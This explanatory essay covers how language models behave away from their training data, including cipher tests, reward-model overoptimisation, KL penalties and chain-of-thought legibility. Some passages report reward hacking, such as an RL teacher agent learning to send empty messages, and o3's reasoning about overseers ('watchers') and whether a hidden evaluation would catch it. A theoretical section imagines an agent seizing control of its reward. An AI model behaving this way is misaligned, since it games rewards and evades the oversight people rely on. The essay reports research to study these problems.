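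But the main difference between these models and a chatbot is their training data, not their size. A model that has only seen "rotate, shift" has no evidence that the instructions matter, because "always rotate and then shift" fits its data just as well as "do what the question says". Web text, by contrast, contains many different instructions with different results. Fine-tuning doesn't remove this problem, because Llama and Qwen each trained on about three million examples of the artificial task, counting repeats, and could have learned to ignore the instructions there. The experiment with three of the four pairs is better evidence, since its training data did show that the instructions matter.

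With further training, the model quickly learned the new pair, even though examples of it made up only 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as patching, since the examples only extend what the model has seen. They also acknowledge that their artificial language may not capture the complexity of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on.

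### Likely answers to unlikely questions

Rot-13 is a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and it is common enough online that large models have learned it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used ciphers like this to test whether a model trained to predict text does worse when the right answer is improbable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable, even though the same mechanical procedure decodes both.

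The frequency of the task also mattered. Rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as the same cipher with a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

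We can picture the cipher errors as the result of combining two kinds of evidence, the letters in the cipher and how common each possible sentence is in human text. Suppose the letters favour the correct decoding over some other sentence by 100 to 1, but the other sentence is 10,000 times as common. Together, the odds favour the wrong sentence by 100 to 1. A closer fit to human text wouldn't necessarily help here, because the model's mistake is to produce a common sentence when the correct answer is a rare one.

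The same thing happened when the correct answer was itself nonsense. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scrambled sentence and asked it to swap each article with the word before it. GPT-4 also changed other words, and its answer began "It flew with a few kinds to take the lying".

Reasoning models do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on one of them, OpenAI's o1. Earlier models had been much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% and 100%. On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than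 into reverse order.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven familiar tasks with changed rules. The changes included adding in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61, swapping the knights and bishops in chess openings, and using a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. The models usually did better than chance but consistently worse than on the normal tasks, and some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The paper also checked whether the models understood the new rules, for example by asking for the next number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the changed tasks.

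Being "near the data" seems to involve both frequency and similarity, and neither is enough to predict these failures. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common. With guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on a popular alternative tuning, and its accuracy on the others generally fell with distance from the standard one.

An altered task may simply be harder than the original. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit, and that people in a hurry might also do worse on altered tasks. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a problem of this kind in GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school maths problems where models had appeared to do worse than on the originals. The drop was statistically significant for only 8 of 20 models. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which explained some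 or all of the drop in several cases.

### What remains of the gap in 2026

A newer test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), uses programming languages that hardly anyone writes. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells, and a program in the language Shakespeare reads like the dialogue of a play. Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 public GitHub projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. They gave five models the same 80 problems in familiar and unfamiliar languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the unfamiliar languages with the documentation in the prompt.

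These languages are deliberately difficult, so a good human programmer would also do worse in Brainfuck than in Python. But the gap nearly disappears for the strongest models when they can use tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times. The table combines results from both papers for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The two test procedures differ in other ways, so only the last two rows are a controlled comparison.

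| What GPT-5.4 could use on the 80 Brainfuck problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running the program | 6.2% |
| Unlimited test runs, but it had to write the Brainfuck itself | 36% |
| Unlimited test runs, and it could write a program to produce the Brainfuck | 99% |

The agents found this last method without any hint in the prompt. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse working code instead of keeping track of every position itself. Generating the Brainfuck with JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well.

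These agents therefore succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This supports part of the view that models work only near their training data, since even the best agents did badly when they had to write Brainfuck directly. But it makes the view less discouraging, because an agent may work out for itself how to make a task familiar. Weaker agents couldn't do this from a description of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems with or without written advice, but 64 when the researchers gave it helper code. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the code.

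Tools helped less in a test of backward reasoning about chess. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a chess position and asked for either a legal game of an exact length that leads to it or the last moves before it. The model failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. One attempt produced an argument that no game of 45 single moves could reach the position because a pawn blocked the bishop's path, but in the known solution the bishop passes before the pawn gets there.

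Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks partly because the model had failed them, so these rates exaggerate its weakness. The wider pool of 58 tasks is a fairer measure, and the model failed at least one of two attempts without tools on 47 of them. Pricope suspects the cause is a lack of worked explanations in the training data, since online collections of such puzzles often give only the final moves. But he did not measure what the data contained, and the test has no equally difficult chess task of a familiar kind for comparison, so the model may have failed just because the puzzles are hard.

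The size of the remaining gap depends on the task and the tools. For simple tasks with a rare twist, it had mostly closed for reasoning models by 2024. In programming in 2026, it was still about 89 percentage points without tools, but close to zero for the best agent with them. None of these newer tests repeats the cipher or base-9 experiments, so they don't show how much of those gaps remains.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

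The inputs discussed so far consist of familiar tokens in unfamiliar arrangements, but a prompt can also contain a token that is almost new to the model. Developers often choose the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is frequent in the first collection and almost absent from the second gets its own token, but the model is trained on hardly any examples of it.

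The network represents each input token as a list of numbers, which start out random. Training adjusts these numbers when the token occurs in the data. If the token almost never occurs, its numbers never come to represent a meaning, and the rest of the network never learns how to use them. Typing the same letters with a space in the middle would avoid the problem, because the software would then split the string into other, familiar tokens.

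The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent Reddit poster. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models couldn't repeat this string. One model responded as if the word were "distribute", and other such tokens led to evasions, insults or strange strings of letters. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens "under-trained" and describe ways to detect them automatically. Developers can then remove them from the vocabulary or block them, so this is one of the easier failures to prevent.

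### Sporgling a morgle

A question can also be unfamiliar because it makes no sense. In 2020 Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered that the sun has one eye. When he asked how to sporgle a morgle, it replied, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." The article *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a new prompt from Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI. The prompt introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense.

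With this instruction and a few examples, GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsensical questions. It missed only a question about the volume of a square, which people also ask by mistake. The model could evidently already tell most nonsense from sense. Without the instruction, it was continuing a list of questions and answers, where a question usually gets an answer, so its reply about the sporgle was a reasonable prediction of the text even though it was useless to the user.

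The new prompt also caused false alarms. GPT-3 accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and most of the seven it rejected were unanswerable, such as a request for somebody's password. But it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this. It still rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, because one of the nonsense examples had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

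Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests the same behaviour in current models. The benchmark's second version has 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, according to Arena, a site that compares AI models. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly objects, partly objects or accepts the nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Then Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70% of the questions, while other companies' models remained far behind. In the May 2026 results, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* lists 34 clear objections and 39 partial ones for GPT-5.5's chat version, which leaves 27 questions where it accepted the nonsense.

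These scores depend partly on how a model phrases its reply. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test, argues that the test rewards clear refusals and so mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply. A model that noticed the problem, mentioned it and then tried to help anyway could score lower than one that stopped at the objection. Still, the large differences between companies' models suggest that later training matters a great deal, since all these models learned from broadly similar human text.

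*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models in 2025 on questions with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. One possible explanation is that the training rewarded guessing, as most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined do. A carefully written prompt improved the results, much as one had with GPT-3.

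### Guessing without looking

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2023) argues that as inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach a constant, which is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This behavior is more cautious than neural networks' reputation for being confidently wrong about strange inputs would suggest.

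That guess depends on how training measures errors. Suppose 70% of the pictures in a collection show dogs and 30% show cats. Someone who had to guess without looking would get the lowest average log loss by always giving dogs a probability of 70%. If the task were to predict a price, with squared error as the penalty, the best blind guess would be the average price. With a large enough penalty for wrong answers, the best blind answer to most questions would be "I don't know".

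Cautious predictions can still produce nonsense. Without any input, a language model's best guess for the next token is based on how often each token occurs overall. Sampling every token from those frequencies would produce word salad, with "the" and "of" scattered among unrelated words. A model probably rarely falls back this far in practice, because its input includes what it has just written, so a few ordinary words make part of the input familiar again.

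A partial fallback to whatever is usual for that kind of text seems more likely. The four-letter answer to a five-letter question and the sentence about the apocalypse both resemble such a fallback, but they don't test the hypothesis, since neither model's predictions had become constant.

### Which failures a reader would notice

Unfamiliar pieces of text tend to cause visible failures. If a model is asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and answers "distribute", the error is obvious. Computer code can also fail visibly, by not running. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write code for drawings, 99% of its programs were valid for ordinary drawings but only 62% for upside-down ones.

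When a task is new but its elements are familiar, a model's output usually looks normal. When asked for an upside-down penguin, GPT-4 drew a recognisable penguin that was upright. Zhao and colleagues found that their larger models often kept writing fluent intermediate steps even as the answers got worse. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports a similar gap between fluency and sound reasoning in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, when a question changes an assumption about the world.

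In these failures, the output has the form that the in-distribution argument predicts, which makes them hard to catch. A reader can spot the upright penguin at a glance, but has to decode the cipher to learn that it doesn't mention the apocalypse. To find the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's chess argument, someone has to produce the 45-move game that the argument was supposed to rule out.

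## What happens when outputs are optimised for a reward

Training a model to get high scores can also move its outputs far from its training data, even on an ordinary prompt. Critics of Grace's argument about faces gave an example. A face generator draws typical faces, but someone could instead start from any picture and keep changing the pixels to raise its score from a program that rates how face-like an image is. Once the score stops rising, the image usually doesn't look like a face to a person.

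Grace's defenders replied that nobody makes faces this way. A generator such as StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting every number to zero, its most probable value, gives a normal face. They also thought the critics had missed the point of Grace's analogy, which was that programs trained on examples don't leave out anything as important as a nose. That is a claim about what models learn, and it can be true even if someone can fool every scoring program.

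The critics answered that producing an excellent essay, rather than a typical one, requires a way to recognise quality that still works on essays unlike any in the data. A harmful plan is also harder to spot than a badly generated face, because it can look good to the people judging it. Even one bad plan in a million might do damage, unlike one bad face.

StyleGAN partly supports both sides. Training pushed its generator to exploit the scoring network's mistakes, but it still learned to draw faces because the scoring network kept learning to catch the generator's latest errors. One critic predicted that the generator would start producing strange images if the scoring network stopped learning. Chatbot developers often use a scoring network that has stopped learning, so they need another way to keep the output normal.

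### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the score alone would ruin the language model even if the scores were perfect, because if one text has the highest score, the best strategy is to produce it every time. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse, with repetitive and less fluent text, in tasks from translation to writing code.

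The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(trained model‖base model),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Unlike log loss, this divergence counts in full any nonsense that the training adds. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this rule is

trained probability = base probability · exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. They interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the starting belief and the reward is new evidence.

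Suppose a model can write only three essays. The ordinary essay has a base probability of 90%, and the reward model correctly gives it a score of 5. The excellent essay has a base probability of 10%, and the reward model correctly gives it an 8. The third essay is a page of gibberish with a base probability of one in a million. It deserves a 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a 10.

| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Gibberish | Average score | Average true quality | KL from base model (nats) |
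|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 0.005% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.005% | 97.1% | 2.9% | 8.1 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002% | 82% | 18% | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | about 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

At first, lowering β makes the excellent essay more common, and the score and the true quality rise together. Below about 0.4 the quality starts to fall, although the score keeps rising. At 0.1 the model writes almost nothing but gibberish.

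The penalty doesn't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. It is 13.8 nats for always producing the gibberish and 2.3 for always producing the excellent essay. At β = 0.1, that difference equals only 1.15 points of reward, which is less than the gibberish's 2-point advantage. Only a base-model probability of exactly zero would rule out the gibberish whatever its reward, and a softmax never gives exactly zero.

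Keeping scores within a fixed range offers some protection. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, the formula can't make any output more than exp(R/β) times as probable as before. With scores from 0 to 10 and β = 1, that factor is about 22,000, so gibberish that started with a one-in-a-million probability could make up at most 2.2% of the output. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million, which is too large to limit how much of the output that gibberish could make up.

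*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and developers have to tune it carefully. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's current probability, so that the model produces outputs in proportion to their rewards. This would preserve variety, but it wouldn't correct a faulty score. With this change, the model in the example with three essays and no KL penalty would write gibberish 10 times out of 23.

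### Better, then worse

Measuring this effect in real language models would require a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against them, and used the large reward model to measure the true quality of the results. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its true quality rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

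They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results well:

gain in quality with best-of-n = d · (a − b·d)

gain in quality with RL = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

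Two methods with the same KL divergence from the original model can allow very different amounts of nonsense. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 nats for n = 60,000. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so it would select gibberish with a probability of one in a million at most 6% of the time. A model trained by RL could produce the same gibberish about three quarters of the time within a limit of 10 nats. The in-distribution argument is therefore more reassuring for best-of-n than the KL divergence alone would imply. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods.

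In their RL runs, adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on the settings.

If each score were the true quality plus random noise, and both followed bell curves of the same width, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but more optimisation would never make the output worse. Since quality did fall, the reward model's errors must have been of another kind. This fits Jenner and Treutlein's worry about scores that are nearly right for most outputs and very wrong for a few.

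*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the worst version of this problem, in which the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem in this case. Suppose ordinary scores run from 0 to 10, but an output with a probability of one in a trillion gets 1,000 by mistake. Producing it 1% of the time adds about 10 points to the average score and raises the KL divergence by only 0.22 nats. The paper also finds cases in which the errors are mild enough for true quality to keep rising.

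Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4, and the formula for RL fitted those results too.

More preference data delays the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

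σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the base model can't raise this limit, so a developer should let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of M.

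Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, with the number of comparisons, M, ranging from 600 to 300,000. When they chose the best n for each M, the gain in quality closely followed √ln M, which grows by only about 40% over that range while M grows 500-fold. For the smallest reward model they trained, ln M fitted almost as well as √ln M. They haven't yet tested the prediction with human judges or actual RL training.

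### A teacher who says nothing

The KL penalty keeps a model close to the base model, but developers want it to stay close to sensible people. Suppose the base model does something 1% of the time that people never do, and otherwise matches them. The divergence measure used in training, KL(people‖base model), is then only about 0.01 nats. A model trained by RL that also does it 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the base model. But its divergence from people, KL(trained model‖people), is infinite, because it does something they never do.

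*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that better prediction won't close this gap. In a new situation, a predictor that accounts for its uncertainty about what people would do must assign some probability to actions they would never take. Training an agent for reward can then make those actions common.

Their theorem is about an ideal predictor, which considers every computer program that could have produced the record of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Once something happens for the first time that takes only a few words to describe, an agent can get nearly the highest possible reward from then on while its total divergence from the predictor stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new event and one further number used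 in planning, plus a small constant.

The proof adds a hidden instruction to a program that predicts people well. Suppose the record of human behaviour ends before 2030 and the instruction is to do whatever gets the most reward from 2030 on. The altered program fits the record exactly as well as the original, because the instruction has never applied. Its only disadvantage is its length, since the predictor halves a program's weight for each extra bit. If the instruction took 20 bits (a real one would take more), the altered program would have about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that followed the altered program after 2030 would diverge from the predictor by a total of at most 20 bits (13.9 nats).

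More data helps only as the simple events that haven't happened yet run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they run out extremely slowly. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it only by seizing control of the reward.

They tested part of the argument with the open base model Mixtral-8x7B. In a written conversation, one copy of the model played a student and an agent trained by RL played the teacher. The agent received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

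With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which were scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

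A divergence limit of 10 nats is enough to let an agent always do something that Mixtral would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's imitation of it. When they made the conversations longer but kept the same total limit, the agent sent empty messages at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

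The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, whereas the theorem is about behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises reward. The self-reinforcing repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 may also have contributed, since it would make Mixtral more likely to predict further empty messages after the first few.

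As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 3% and 0%, the action gets 0%. The probabilities of all the actions then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

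The method can make it very likely that the set contains the true description of the people. If it does, any agent close to the pessimistic predictor is at least as close to the people. The agent's requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a predictor for a large language model, so the researchers couldn't test it. They also expect it to limit how far an AI could surpass people.

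### Chains of thought that nobody can read

RL can also change a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models largely by checking whether the final answer is right, so the reward doesn't directly depend on whether anyone can follow the chain of thought.

In theory, a reward that doesn't depend on legibility shouldn't make the reasoning illegible. In the formula that Korbak and colleagues derive, two texts with the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model. If the base model wrote clear reasoning a thousand times as often as garbled reasoning, and both led to the right answer equally often, the trained model would keep that ratio. Illegible reasoning must therefore either raise the score or come from training that departs from the formula, for example because the KL penalty is weak or absent.

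*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models in 2025. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning but then gave readable answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among models with the same type of training, in larger models. Cutting off the chains of thought where they became hard to read reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the illegible parts were useful.

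At least for R1, much of the garbling seems to have come from the server. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 test with the same code but a different company, Novita, running the model. The test used 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The table compares the results with those from Targon, which ran the model for the original paper.

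| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Wrong answers on the questions with the least legible reasoning at Targon | 78% | 48% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas the paper had reported scores above 7 for 29% of Targon's. As far as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* could establish, numerical precision doesn't explain the difference, because both companies ran R1 at the same reduced precision. Novita's answers were also better, which suggests that Targon's version was faulty. If so, the case resembles ChatGPT's nonsense output in 2024 (such as "clickies"), which came from a fault in the software that chose the tokens.

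The paper's author found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper doesn't support some of its claims with good evidence. He still thought its results for QwQ might hold, though he wasn't confident.

OpenAI's o3 is a better example of odd reasoning because the evidence comes from its own developer. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's study with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, o3 used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than people do on the web. Some unusual words had a fairly stable meaning, such as "watchers", which often meant human overseers. Others had no fixed meaning and appeared in phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

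In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of how this vocabulary developed during o3's training. The researchers examined versions from before any safety training, while RL was making the model better at its tasks. Words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this. A reader who took "scoreboard" in its ordinary sense would have misunderstood the reasoning.

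The content of the reasoning changed too. In alignment tests, the share of chains of thought mentioning that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to about 21%. In one test, the model wrote about whether a "hidden evaluation" would catch it changing its answers. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training, so the model wasn't simply learning to cheat.

### Whether the strange text does any work

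Researchers disagree about whether strange text helps a model find the right answer or is a useless by-product. If it helps, stronger training for reward could produce more of it. If it is a by-product, developers could remove it without making the model worse. Different kinds of strange text may have different causes.

The 53% fall in accuracy is weak evidence that garbled text helps, because a model that has to stop early also loses any readable steps it would have written later. R1 did better with legible reasoning in the rerun, but the paper's author points out that garbled reasoning could still be better than none. In another of his tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible and illegible attempts were right about equally often overall.

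One user put the odd words that o3 uses most often into a prompt. The model ignored them and did the task, but when the user substituted other random words, its output mentioned them and they affected the answer. This suggests that o3 treats its odd words as filler when they appear in a user's prompt, but this was one informal test, and the words may work differently in the model's own reasoning.

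One of the researchers who studied o3 attributes the repetition in phrases like "disclaim disclaim" mostly to the later safety training, and the changes in meaning to RL for performance. If that is right, the most garbled examples from o3 are poor evidence about what RL does when it rewards only correct answers.

Some text that looks like a new private language is closer to human notes. DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long chains of thought, drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning gets longer. One reader of hundreds of these chains found that the abbreviations often save no tokens, so they don't seem to be a more efficient code. For example, the model shortened "Dog", which is one token, to "Dg", which is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when written out in full.

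The same model sometimes inserts Chinese words, and occasionally it gets a character wrong in the way that people do when they type by sound. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned these errors from people's hasty notes. Its reasoning is less polished than an article, but it is still in-distribution in the sense that people write this way. RL may have made this untidy kind of text more common in the model's outputs without adding anything new.

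Tests of more recent models have had mixed results. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how legible a model's reasoning is by how useful it is to other models. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, gave small models increasingly long portions of them, and checked how often the small models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last on this measure. Across the 12 models, higher accuracy went with slightly less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39).

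But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate models, ranked first, so a model can perform well with reasoning that others can use. A low rank also doesn't mean that the reasoning was garbled. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was fairly short and the least repetitive of all, and it may have skipped steps that a small model needs.

Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Even if the full chains of thought were available and readable, they wouldn't settle whether RL tends to make reasoning illegible, because developers can train a model to write readable reasoning and outsiders usually don't know whether they did.

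## Whether outputs can go beyond the human record and still make sense

The in-distribution argument and the view that models work only near their data both assume that text people would hardly ever write is probably nonsense. Most such text is nonsense, but every new theorem is also something nobody had written before, and so is almost every chess game after about the first fifteen moves. If the assumption were strictly true, a model could never do better than people without producing nonsense.

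### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the training task does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote its training text. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes together with their factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The writer could pick 89 and 97 first and multiply them, but a model has to factor 8,633 to predict the next number. If it can't, and divides its probability equally among the 24 primes small enough to be the smaller factor, its log loss at that point is about 3.2 nats. If it can, the loss is close to zero. Training therefore continues to reward improvement after the model can do everything the writer did.

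Yudkowsky acknowledges that when the primes are very large, the model's task is practically impossible, though the writer's is still easy. Other cases are less extreme. A model has to predict experimental results that scientists only had to report. It also needs detailed knowledge of a particular person to predict which slip they will make, though people make slips without any effort. The generator in a GAN has an easier task than a predictive model, because it could fill the list with any primes as long as the lines looked right.

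Some readers of the post accepted this point but thought Yudkowsky concluded too much from it. Knowing that a task rewards superhuman ability isn't enough to predict how much of that ability a particular network will acquire. One reader also complained that the title is about what GPT models are, while the argument is only about what their training rewards.

Any ability a model acquires this way may also stay hidden. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses exactly which errors you would make and performs them. The audience sees only the errors, even though she is less error-prone than you are. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicts weak chess players' moves will play weak chess when sampled at temperature 1.

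### Better chess than the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens at lower temperatures. They trained three small models on records of human games from the chess site Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1,000 for the first model, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. The models received only the moves and results as text, with no board and no rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

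The researchers rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, which removes nearly all randomness, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 each reached about 1,500. By the usual rating formula, even a 450-point lead means an expected score of about 93% against the weaker player.

This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among three blunders. A model that matches the players chooses the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 57%, and close to temperature zero the model almost always chooses the best move, as if the players had voted on it.

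Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally represented in every position, a perfectly fitted model with plain sampling is an average of the players and so can't outperform the best of them. The improvement therefore came from lowering the sampling temperature, which moves the model's outputs away from the training distribution. Greedy decoding, which takes that change to its limit, made GPT-2 repeat itself in most of its long passages. The change helps in chess because a position usually has a best move, which isn't true of the next word in a story.

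A vote fails when most voters make the same mistake, which may be why the third model did not surpass the 1,500-rated players in its data. In common positions, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1,500-rated player from a 2,000-rated one. This explanation is plausible but untested, since there are only three data sets to compare.

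Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's average chance of winning by only about two percentage points, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the increase was more than five points.

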